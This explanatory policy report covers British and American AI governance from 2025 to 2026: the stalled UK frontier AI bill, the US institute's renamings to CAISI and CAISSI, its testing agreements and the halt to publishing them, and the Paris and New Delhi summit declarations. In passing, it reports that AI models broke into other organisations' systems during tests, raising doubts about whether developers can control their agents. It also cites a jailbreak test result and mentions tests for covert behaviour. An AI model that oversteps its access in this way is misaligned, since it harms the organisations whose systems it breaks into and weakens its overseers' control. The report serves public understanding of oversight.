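A statute could have given the institute, or a regulator working with it, a right to demand access. Shortly after the King's Speech of July 2024, Kyle said the government remained committed to AI legislation, according to PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025). More than a year later, City AM reported, ministers had not even published a consultation.

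The campaign group ControlAI says the government had also promised, in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, to make the institute a statutory body. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the junior minister Clark replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use" (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). This differs from the approach in Labour's manifesto. A financial regulator can tell a bank how to use a model, but it has little say over how the developer trains or tests the model.

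In January 2026, Narayan answered another question about the bill by saying that the government "does not speculate on legislation" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The King's Speech of 13 May announced 37 bills but no plans to regulate AI further, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). One of the bills would let businesses test innovative AI products under temporarily relaxed rules.

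Burnham took office in July 2026, the same month that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The government's AI update of 7 September still listed no frontier AI bill. The next day Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence by an AI system's ability to overcome human authorities and seriously damage national security. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support the bill but were exploring narrower measures. On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill.

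Narayan told an audience at Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought he was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that copies their work without a licence, but this is not a ban on training. Narayan's argument also has little bearing on the bill Labour had promised, because the leading developers train their models abroad and sell them in Britain.

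In his speech of 12 October, Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that he had offered "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". A week later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on AI incidents, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow.

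Commentators disagree about how broad the amendment's powers are. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. Miller, in *Cyber security*, written after a Commons debate in late November, described a much narrower power to gather information once the loss of "oversight or control" of an AI agent has caused an incident. Both are opinion pieces, and future regulations may settle the disagreement. Parliament had not passed the bill by the start of December.

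A month after ministers tabled the amendment, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The MPs listed ten gaps, including no statutory powers to access models, require incident reports or halt a release. They called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. On 30 November Burnham told another committee that he would seek an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plans, which include the cyber bill and a new Cabinet committee but no frontier AI bill.

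The missing law matters much more to developers than the new name. The institute had never been able to compel them to do anything, so renaming it removed no obligations. A statute could have required them to provide their models for testing.

Such a law could have made testing a condition of selling Mythos 5.1 in Britain, but it couldn't have forced Anthropic, an American company, to defy the White House. Anthropic might have kept the model out of Britain instead. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had already delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US. Even so, a company that refused testing would have lost British sales, while under the voluntary arrangement it could refuse and still sell the model.

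## What changed when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed, twice?

Neither renaming stopped the institute from testing AI models. The first, in June 2025, narrowed the range of risks it was supposed to study and gave it new tasks concerning foreign models and foreign regulation. The second, in autumn 2026, added "super intelligence" to its title but did not change its work. The changes that weakened the institute most had little to do with its name. In 2026 the White House forced out a director, stopped the publication of test results and arranged for senior staff to report to White House officials.

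### The statement of June 2025

On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and remain part of NIST. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." But the institute had never regulated anyone. Its guidelines were voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen to let it test their models.

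The rest of the statement lists tasks, several of which the old institute already had. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* described the old institute's task as creating measures that businesses could use to test AI systems before launch. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* also listed assessing risks, publishing safety benchmarks and running a consortium of outside organisations. The institute had also worked with safety bodies in other countries, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*.

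| Task | AI Safety Institute | CAISI, as announced in June 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing new models | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on access before and after release | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Small |
| Risks to study | Growing risks from powerful AI systems, with partners also working on discrimination and synthetic content | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Narrower |
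| Guidance for developers | Tests, benchmarks and guidelines on safety | Guidelines on security, and help for industry in writing voluntary standards | "Security" in place of "safety" |
| Foreign models | Not listed as a separate task | Evaluations of "adversary" systems, including hidden backdoors and foreign influence | New |
| Other governments | Joint work with other countries' safety institutes | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad | Close to a reversal |
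| Relations with industry | A consortium, and agreements with two developers | Industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI | Broader |

Testers know how to measure Lutnick's examples of demonstrable risks, at least roughly. They can give a model a hacking exercise and see whether it succeeds. Loss of control is harder to demonstrate in advance, and Lutnick didn't list it, though the words "such as" show that his list wasn't exhaustive. Biden's order had named evading human control through deception as an example of a dangerous capability. Lutnick did ask CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but he mentioned it only in connection with adversaries' systems. Anyone worried about deceptive AI would want the same tests on American models.

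The task concerning foreign regulation was the sharpest break. NIST is a measurement agency, and the old institute had treated its foreign counterparts as colleagues. CAISI now had to represent American interests against rules their governments might write, and to help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. It could still share test methods with them, since governments can do that while disagreeing about law. But a foreign regulator now had some reason to ask whether CAISI's technical advice also served American companies.

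Opinions at the time differed on how much had changed. Investing News Network saw a sharp departure from Biden's approach. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson wanted the institute to survive and had a motive to praise the officials who had spared it, but he was right about the testing, which continued. He also asked Congress to give CAISI enough money and authority, which Congress did not do.

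### Staff and partners

Part of the narrowing had begun before June. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, a year after her appointment. In early March, NIST sent new terms to the consortium of outside scientists who contributed to the institute's research. Ajker Patrika's *যুক্তরাষ্ট্রে এআই মডেল থেকে ‘আদর্শিক পক্ষপাত’ দূর করার নির্দেশ বিজ্ঞানীদের*, a Bangladeshi newspaper report, said NIST had removed the references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". NIST had also removed the encouragement to find and correct models' discrimination by sex, race, age or wealth, and the work on authenticating content and labelling synthetic images and text. It asked instead for work on reducing "ideological bias" and strengthening America's position in AI.

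This was a rollback, because it removed subjects that partners had been working on or could have taken up. British ministers said their renamed institute would not focus on bias, while American officials kept bias on the agenda but changed which kind they meant. Ajker Patrika reported that Stella Biderman, executive director of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, said the changes came directly from the White House. She thought NIST had to rewrite the plan for the institute to survive.

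The institute also lost staff, though it is unclear how many. Ajker Patrika reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team then led by Elon Musk, had targeted NIST and that several employees had lost their jobs, but did not say how many of them worked on AI. In November 2026 the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* mentioned departures from the center, also without a number. Musk's company, xAI, was one of the developers whose models the institute might test, so his team's role in the cuts was awkward even if nobody intended to weaken the testing.

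### Chinese models

CAISI took up its new task of evaluating foreign models within four months. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which it found lagged behind the best American models in performance, cost and security. In one test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when evaluators used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

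These results suited Lutnick, and CAISI, which has orders to promote American technology, is not an ideal judge of competing models. But it used ordinary safety testing, much like the British institute's work on jailbreaks, and researchers elsewhere can repeat the tests because DeepSeek's models are open. Outsiders can't repeat tests on an unreleased American model, so the public may have only CAISI's or the developer's account of the results.

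### The testing agreements

CAISI kept the two agreements that its predecessor had signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, but renegotiated them. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the renegotiation brought the partnerships into line with Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan of July 2025. In that plan, the White House also told CAISI to lead evaluations related to national security. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

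By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That is about two a month if the count starts with the agreements of August 2024. NIST did not list the evaluations or say how many took place under each name, and the total doesn't show how thorough they were. Even so, the total makes it unlikely that testing stopped when the institute dropped "safety" from its name.

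The agreements give government testers several kinds of access:

- **Access before release.** Evaluators can examine a model while the developer still has time to change it, and can go on testing it after the release.
- **Models with fewer safeguards.** Developers often supply versions with their safety rules weakened or removed. An ordinary model may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the refusal hides whether it knows. Testers who want to know what someone could get out of the model after a successful jailbreak need a version that answers.
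- **Classified testing.** Evaluators can work in secure facilities, where they can use secret information about weapons or cyberattacks to judge a model's answers. This went further than Lutnick's statement, which had asked CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations.
- **Specialists from other agencies.** People from across government can take part in the tests, and give feedback through a task force on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

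NIST's announcement says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to delay or block a release. If testers found that a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, they could tell the developer and warn other agencies, but the developer would decide what to do. The old institute couldn't block a release either, so neither renaming took a veto away from the government.

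The government had other ways to intervene. In June 2026, after the US had blocked Anthropic's Mythos, Lutnick cleared it for use by companies and agencies, saying he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). Nothing in NIST's description of the agreements would have allowed CAISI to impose such a block, although a test result might inform a decision of this kind.

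*Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, in Tom's Hardware, concluded that the center's core function had remained "largely the same". It also said that every major American frontier developer was participating, although Meta was not one of the five participants. On paper this was the institute's high point, because it had agreements with more than twice as many developers as under Biden, and they covered more sensitive tests.

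### The weakening of 2026

On 11 May, Reuters found that the announcement, published six days earlier, had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). The department did not immediately explain why. The following month, the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they finished a new executive order on frontier models (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, carried by the Hindustan Times).

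The White House had already intervened in the choice of director. In April CAISI hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, and he lost it after four days. The Associated Press wrote that he was fired, while the Journal's sources said the White House had asked him to resign. The Washington Post, as cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that officials were worried about his connection to Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons.

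This was a harmful way to treat a testing body, because people who can evaluate frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. If a past job at certain companies disqualifies candidates, CAISI has fewer qualified people to choose from. Burns had already given up the shares that would have created the most obvious conflict of interest.

His successor, Chris Fall, came from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. Fall resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and officials expected to name a permanent head within weeks. They still hadn't done so by 8 November, when the Associated Press reported on CAISI.

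The halt to publication was more damaging. In June, after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on voluntary access to frontier models, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. The Journal's sources said the center was still evaluating models internally. Some officials believed Cairncross wanted more control over the evaluations, and they resented an order that gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

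Five months after the instruction, the Associated Press reported that the center was still not publishing its research. There is a case for some secrecy. A detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks could help attackers, and a developer might be less willing to hand over an unreleased model if a public report were likely to reveal its weaknesses. These risks justify leaving out details or delaying a report until the developer has fixed a problem, but they are weaker grounds for publishing nothing.

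Publication matters more for CAISI than for a regulator because CAISI can tell a company about a fault but can't order it to fix one. A company that ignores a private warning risks less embarrassment than one that ignores a public report. The halt in publication therefore removed much of the center's influence, even though its agreements and evaluations continued. It also kept outside researchers from finding mistakes in the government's tests.

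Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press. By then OpenAI had called for more money and support for the center. The Journal's account suggests why a developer would lobby for the agency that tests its models. Analysts thought national security officials might judge a model too risky and slow its release, whereas CAISI had no such power and already had working relationships with the companies. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, warned against an overzealous testing process, regardless of who ran it.

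Some research did come out through a partner, the data company Scale AI, which in October published DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry knowledge with both useful and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the government had chosen the subject. The roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested generally answered around 50 per cent of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. Scale and the institute had announced the partnership in February 2025, under the institute's original name, so it had outlasted both renamings. But one company's benchmark doesn't replace the government's own assessments.

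The Associated Press found that the center has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Yet its tasks now include work on foreign models, industry standards and other countries' regulations. Having so little money for this much work may partly explain the center's low profile.

The narrow list of risks became harder to defend that summer, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Lutnick's list covered cybersecurity failures like these, but the break-ins also raised the question of whether the developers could control their own AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps without constant human direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. Older tests of a travel-booking agent, for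 example, checked only whether it had booked the right flight, but an evaluator has to examine every step to find a serious mistake along the way.

The center's place in government was also changing. In April Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage it, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a 12 October summary of reporting by The Information. According to the same article, three senior officials would move to the White House and report to the two men. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, but the two accounts support each other.

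Critics feared that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen. An office close to the president can influence a decision about a dangerous model sooner than a unit inside NIST can, but political staff can also overrule it more easily. Outsiders would struggle to learn whether findings had been changed, because an informal arrangement leaves little record of who changed what and there are no published assessments to compare with the decisions.

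### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

The second renaming followed a White House lunch with technology executives on 29 September 2026. That day Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The stated reason is that the technology has far outgrown its original name (full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). Trump told reporters that "the other word is a fake word", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Both outlets connected the order with his belief that the technology had a branding problem, at a time when polls showed strong public support for stricter rules.

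The order does not mention CAISI, but within two weeks news reports were calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in which "AI" now stands for "Advancing Innovation". Replacing "AI" with "SI" in the old name would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", so someone chose to put innovation before standards.

Section 3 of Trump's order defines super intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, a category broad enough to include a modest forecasting program. Most researchers use the term for a system that surpasses humans at practically every mental task, which no current model does. The order's definition holds until the president or Congress changes it, and Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new one for legislation. Because the order kept the existing legal definition, the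 center's subject matter stayed the same, and its new name did not give it the task of preparing for systems more capable than people.

The order also leaves much of the old vocabulary in place. It applies "to the maximum extent permitted by law" to websites, letters, reports and other documents that are not statutes, but it does not require agencies to alter earlier regulations, contracts or grants. By the next day, NIST had retitled its topic page *Super intelligence*, but the page still linked to the AI Risk Management Framework under its original name.

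Rebranding on this scale takes work even when nothing else changes. NASA drew up a four-phase schedule running into December, according to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. One planned technical change was likely to disrupt software that depended on the old labels. For the testing center, the new name probably caused little disruption beyond the confusion of having a third name in 16 months.

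### The missing statute

By May 2026, when Tom's Hardware reported on the agreements, Congress had passed none of the bills introduced to give the center a permanent legal basis. Because no statute established the institute, Lutnick could rename it and rewrite its tasks in a press release. A law fixing its name would have prevented the first renaming and probably the second, since Trump's order does not override statutes.

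A statute could also have protected the center's work. If Congress had required it to publish its assessments, with an exception for dangerous details, Cairncross could not have stopped publication with an instruction alone, and the members who asked questions in August could have pointed to a legal duty. Congress could have also placed the center under NIST's director and specified who could give it orders, which would have made it harder to set up an informal reporting line to the White House.

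A law would have helped less with the other weaknesses. Presidents can dismiss the heads of most executive agencies, including those that Congress created, so Burns might have lost his job anyway. Even a permanent agency can be short of money, because Congress decides its funding each year.

The lack of a statute also doesn't explain why the institute became weaker. UK AISI has no statute either, so both governments could do what they liked with their testing bodies. British ministers renamed theirs but increased its staff and funding and let it keep publishing, while the White House restricted what CAISI could publish and took more control of its management.

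## Why did the US and UK refuse to sign the Paris declaration, and did they drop anything by refusing?

The US and UK dropped no existing commitment by refusing to sign. The Paris declaration was a new, non-binding text with almost nothing about severe risks, and neither government appears to have withdrawn from what it had signed at Bletchley and Seoul. The Americans objected to AI regulation in general, while the British wanted more practical detail and more on national security. A year later, both endorsed the declaration from the next summit, in New Delhi, though it met the British objections no better than the Paris declaration had.

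### The declaration

France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. In the summit's declaration, titled the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, the signatories listed six priorities: wider access to AI, systems that are "safe, secure and trustworthy" among other qualities, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, sustainability, and international coordination on governance.

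They also described practical measures, most of which didn't depend on who signed. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Germany, had founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The International Energy Agency was setting up an observatory on AI's energy use, due to open on 10 April, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*. A network of observatories would study AI's effects on work. Participants also repeated an earlier promise to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, both through the United Nations.

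The declaration was not binding. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), dated 4 February, presents the text for approval as an "NBI", the EU's abbreviation for a non-binding instrument. All the EU delegations had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). A text was therefore circulating at least a week before the signing, so the refusals were probably not last-minute reactions to its wording.

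The declaration has very little on severe risks. Only its fifth paragraph, which is three sentences long, is mainly about safety. In it, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity", such as disinformation. They don't mention weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or the testing of frontier models anywhere in the declaration.

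Press reports disagree about how many countries signed. The official list has 58, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60 signatories. The French presidency published the list in *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (Élysée, 2025), and the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published it in English.

Another release of the same date, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), looks like an earlier version. Its list of countries is also numbered to 58, but it repeats Estonia and omits Cambodia, so it names only 57. It also lists 15 organisations, from the UN to the AI company Hugging Face. Climate Action counted 61 countries, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64 signatories of all kinds. Late signatures may explain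 the higher counts. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the Élysée said on the day that more countries could join.

Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey also signed at Bletchley but, like the US and UK, are missing from the list of 58 signatories in Paris. Their absence attracted less attention because they had not led the earlier work on AI safety.

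### Comparison with Bletchley

| | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Paris declaration (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Deliberate misuse and loss of control, with particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation; also bias and privacy | Threats to information integrity; also inequality between countries, market concentration, energy use and effects on jobs |
| Actions promised | Identify shared safety risks, build evidence about them, develop national policies and testing tools, and support a research network on frontier safety | Support public-interest AI, study energy and jobs, start a UN dialogue and scientific panel, and continue work on transparency |
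| Follow-up | A further meeting in 2024 and later AI safety summits | Events already planned by others, including a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum on AI ethics |

Australia signed both, and *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) presented the Paris statement as building on the first. That overstates the connection, because the Paris signatories praised the earlier summits but did not add to their work on frontier models.

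The Bletchley declaration, which both the US and the UK signed, had already covered the social and economic subjects in the Paris text, including fairness, human rights, the digital divide and the UN's development goals. It also contained a detailed passage on the most capable models, which the Paris text lacked. A government that cared mainly about severe risks therefore had little to lose by refusing to sign in Paris.

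### The American reasons

Business Recorder reported that neither government immediately explained its refusal. The closest the US came to an explanation was Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit on the day the declaration came out.

In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He wanted American technology to remain the world's standard, and AI to create jobs and stay free of ideological bias. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies, because small firms find it harder to pay for legal compliance.

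US Vice President JD Vance's examples of excessive regulation were two EU laws, the Digital Services Act, which regulates how online platforms handle content, and the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers personal data. Companies can face large fines under both. The Paris declaration sets no rules or fines for companies, so opposition to excessive regulation doesn't explain why the US refused to sign it.

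Other objections in Vance's speech relate more directly to the declaration's text. He objected to governments stopping adults from reading opinions that officials consider misinformation, while the Paris signatories had promised to address risks to information integrity. He also accused friendly countries of driving reliable power off their grids, while the signatories wanted AI to be environmentally sustainable. The administration probably disliked the declaration's political priorities and saw it as a step towards European-style rules, even though it wasn't itself a regulation.

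Vance called for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI instead of strangling it, so he did not reject international rules altogether. The president's science adviser took a harder line a year later, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He also complained about "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity". By then the administration was objecting to something that was actually in the declaration, because he criticised the UN dialogue on AI governance that the Paris signatories had promised to start.

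In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised the speech as a rejection of Europe's precautionary approach, in which governments restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. That approach can delay useful products, and Vance had a fair point about compliance costs. But these are arguments about binding laws, and a government could have signed the declaration and still opposed every such law.

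China and the EU both signed the declaration, so the split over signing was simpler than the widening three-way rift over AI that the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described, citing the speech as evidence. China has strict controls on AI content, and the EU has a comprehensive AI law. If two governments with such different systems could accept the same text, it can't have required much of either.

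### The British reasons

The UK gave more specific reasons. A government spokesperson said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. HCAMag published part of the statement.

The complaint about governance was accurate. The signatories call for "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" and a "global reflection", but they don't specify who should make decisions, by when, or what should happen if countries disagree. The UK had applied a looser standard as host at Bletchley, where countries agreed to act on frontier risks "as appropriate", though the Bletchley text did at least give governments a list of things to work on.

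The complaint about national security was stronger. A footnote limits the Paris declaration to civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits, so nobody could have expected a section on military systems. But the limit still allowed governments to discuss biological weapons and cyberattacks, since a criminal can attempt either with a civilian model. The Bletchley signatories had named biotechnology and cybersecurity as special concerns. Three days after the refusal, UK ministers gave the same security risks as their reason for renaming the AI Safety Institute, so their explanation for refusing was at least consistent with the rest of their policy.

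The spokesperson said the UK had joined other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. The sustainability agreement was probably the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, whose 91 partners included ten countries and 37 technology companies, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). Unlike the Trump administration, British ministers evidently had no objection to signing a statement about AI and the environment, although they may also have wanted to avoid opposing Washington on the main text.

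Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, said the UK government risked damaging its credibility as a leader on trustworthy AI by refusing to sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity and wanted governments to give more attention to the security risks of advanced models. His criticism supports the British view of the text, but he was arguing for a stronger agreement. The UK did not publish an alternative text to fill the gaps it complained about.

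### The earlier commitments

The US and UK dropped no existing commitments by refusing to sign the Paris declaration. No official lost a task, no company was released from a promise, and both governments were as committed to the Bletchley and Seoul texts on 12 February as they had been on 10 February. When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, by contrast, he cancelled instructions that agencies had been following the day before.

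Neither the US nor the UK appears to have announced a withdrawal from Bletchley or Seoul since refusing to sign in Paris. The British government still publishes the Bletchley Declaration on a web page that lists both countries among the participants. It updated the page on 13 February 2025, two days after the refusal. The update may have been purely technical, but the government could easily have added a note then if either country had left.

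This is weak evidence that they kept their promises, because a government that has lost interest in a declaration gains little by announcing it.

The UK later expanded its testing institute, in keeping with the Bletchley promise to develop public expertise and tools for safety testing. The US also continued to test models, but its officials turned against the purpose of the Bletchley declaration, and it abandoned much of the policy behind the text without formally withdrawing. In 2023 the US had resolved with the other signatories to "intensify and sustain" cooperation on frontier risks. In New Delhi, Kratsios argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protected established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy.

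At Seoul, ministers had hoped to propose thresholds for severe risks before the French summit. The Paris declaration, which France, Germany, Japan and others signed, contains no thresholds and doesn't explain what happened to them. The signatories did no better on this promise than the countries that refused, so a signature in Paris is not much of a guide to whether a government continued the work begun at Seoul.

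### The New Delhi declaration

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, and this time both countries endorsed the declaration. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists them among 90 countries, along with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and organisations when the text came out, so a few probably joined afterwards.

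The declaration is even softer than the Paris one. Its signatories mostly "take note of" voluntary projects, including a charter on wider access to AI and guidance on training workers. In a short section on "Secure and Trusted AI", they recognise the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and mention a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. The declaration does not use the words "safety" or "risk", or mention Bletchley or Seoul.

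The US had little reason to object to this declaration. Its signatories promise to respect national sovereignty, and they refer to energy efficiency where the Paris signatories had wanted sustainable AI. They don't call for a UN dialogue on governance. Kratsios had warned other countries at the summit against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic", but that phrase also fairly describes the declaration his own government endorsed. The administration was evidently willing to sign a symbolic text if it disliked nothing in it.

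Kratsios also offered governments a different kind of cooperation, based on buying American technology. He announced new financing for developing countries that import it and a plan to send technical volunteers through the Peace Corps, the US government's overseas volunteer agency. These programmes involve far more money and staff than a declaration does, and they might give the US more influence over how other countries use AI than taking part in a UN dialogue would.

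The UK's signature on the New Delhi text is harder to explain. In Paris the UK had wanted practical clarity on global governance and more on national security, but the New Delhi text has no such clarity and only one vague reference to "potential security aspects". If those had been firm conditions for signing, the UK should have refused again.

Perhaps ministers had stopped expecting much from these declarations, or thought a text with so few demands needed less scrutiny. American participation may also have mattered, since the UK could sign alongside its closest ally in New Delhi but not in Paris. The signatures alone can't show which explanation is right, but they make it hard to accept the reasons given in Paris as the full account.

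Kratsios welcomed the change in the summits' names from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but he doubted that it was much more than "cosmetic" because he thought international meetings were still too fearful of AI. The declarations also lost their discussion of dangerous capabilities between Bletchley and New Delhi, so someone worried about severe risks would say the change was substantive.

### The network of safety institutes

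Governments continued to cooperate on safety testing outside the summit declarations. The network that leaders had proposed at Seoul became the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the US hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were the EU and nine countries, including the US and UK.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The new name left out "safety", although Canada, Japan and South Korea still used the word for their own institutes. The change suited the US and UK, which had already dropped the word, and the new name describes the part of the work that governments could still agree on. Testers can compare ways of measuring a model's hacking ability even if one government wants to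 regulate the model and another wants to export it.

The network's members do technical work. They compare evaluation methods and run joint tests, in which several institutes try the same exercises on a model and look for differences in the results. One exercise in 2025 covered AI agents. Such work can expose mistakes that a single institute would miss, such as when a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in another language.

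The network never had powers over developers or its own members, so the renaming removed none. Like the Bletchley Declaration, it depends on governments choosing to take part. But its members have to supply staff and share methods, which makes it easier to notice when one stops contributing. The New Delhi signatories took note of a similarly named body, the International Network of AI for Science Institutions, which is meant to help researchers use AI in their work and has no role in testing frontier models.

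## Why did the White House issue a new order on frontier model testing in 2026?

The White House issued the order because AI models had become good enough at hacking to worry the administration, which had opposed government scrutiny of them. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 lets developers voluntarily show such models to federal agencies before other organisations get them. It covers fewer risks than President Biden's order did. Members of Congress have since introduced bills that would make review compulsory, but none had become law by the end of November.

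### From Mythos to the order

The law firm Lewis Brisbois, in *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, attributed the change of policy to the capabilities of new models. It called the order a notable departure for an administration that had revoked Biden's order on its first day. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners instead of releasing it publicly, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A model that is very good at finding software flaws can help criminals exploit them, but banks and software companies have time to repair the flaws if they get the model first.

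President Trump was due to sign a first version of the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). He also said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead in AI, according to the newsletter binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

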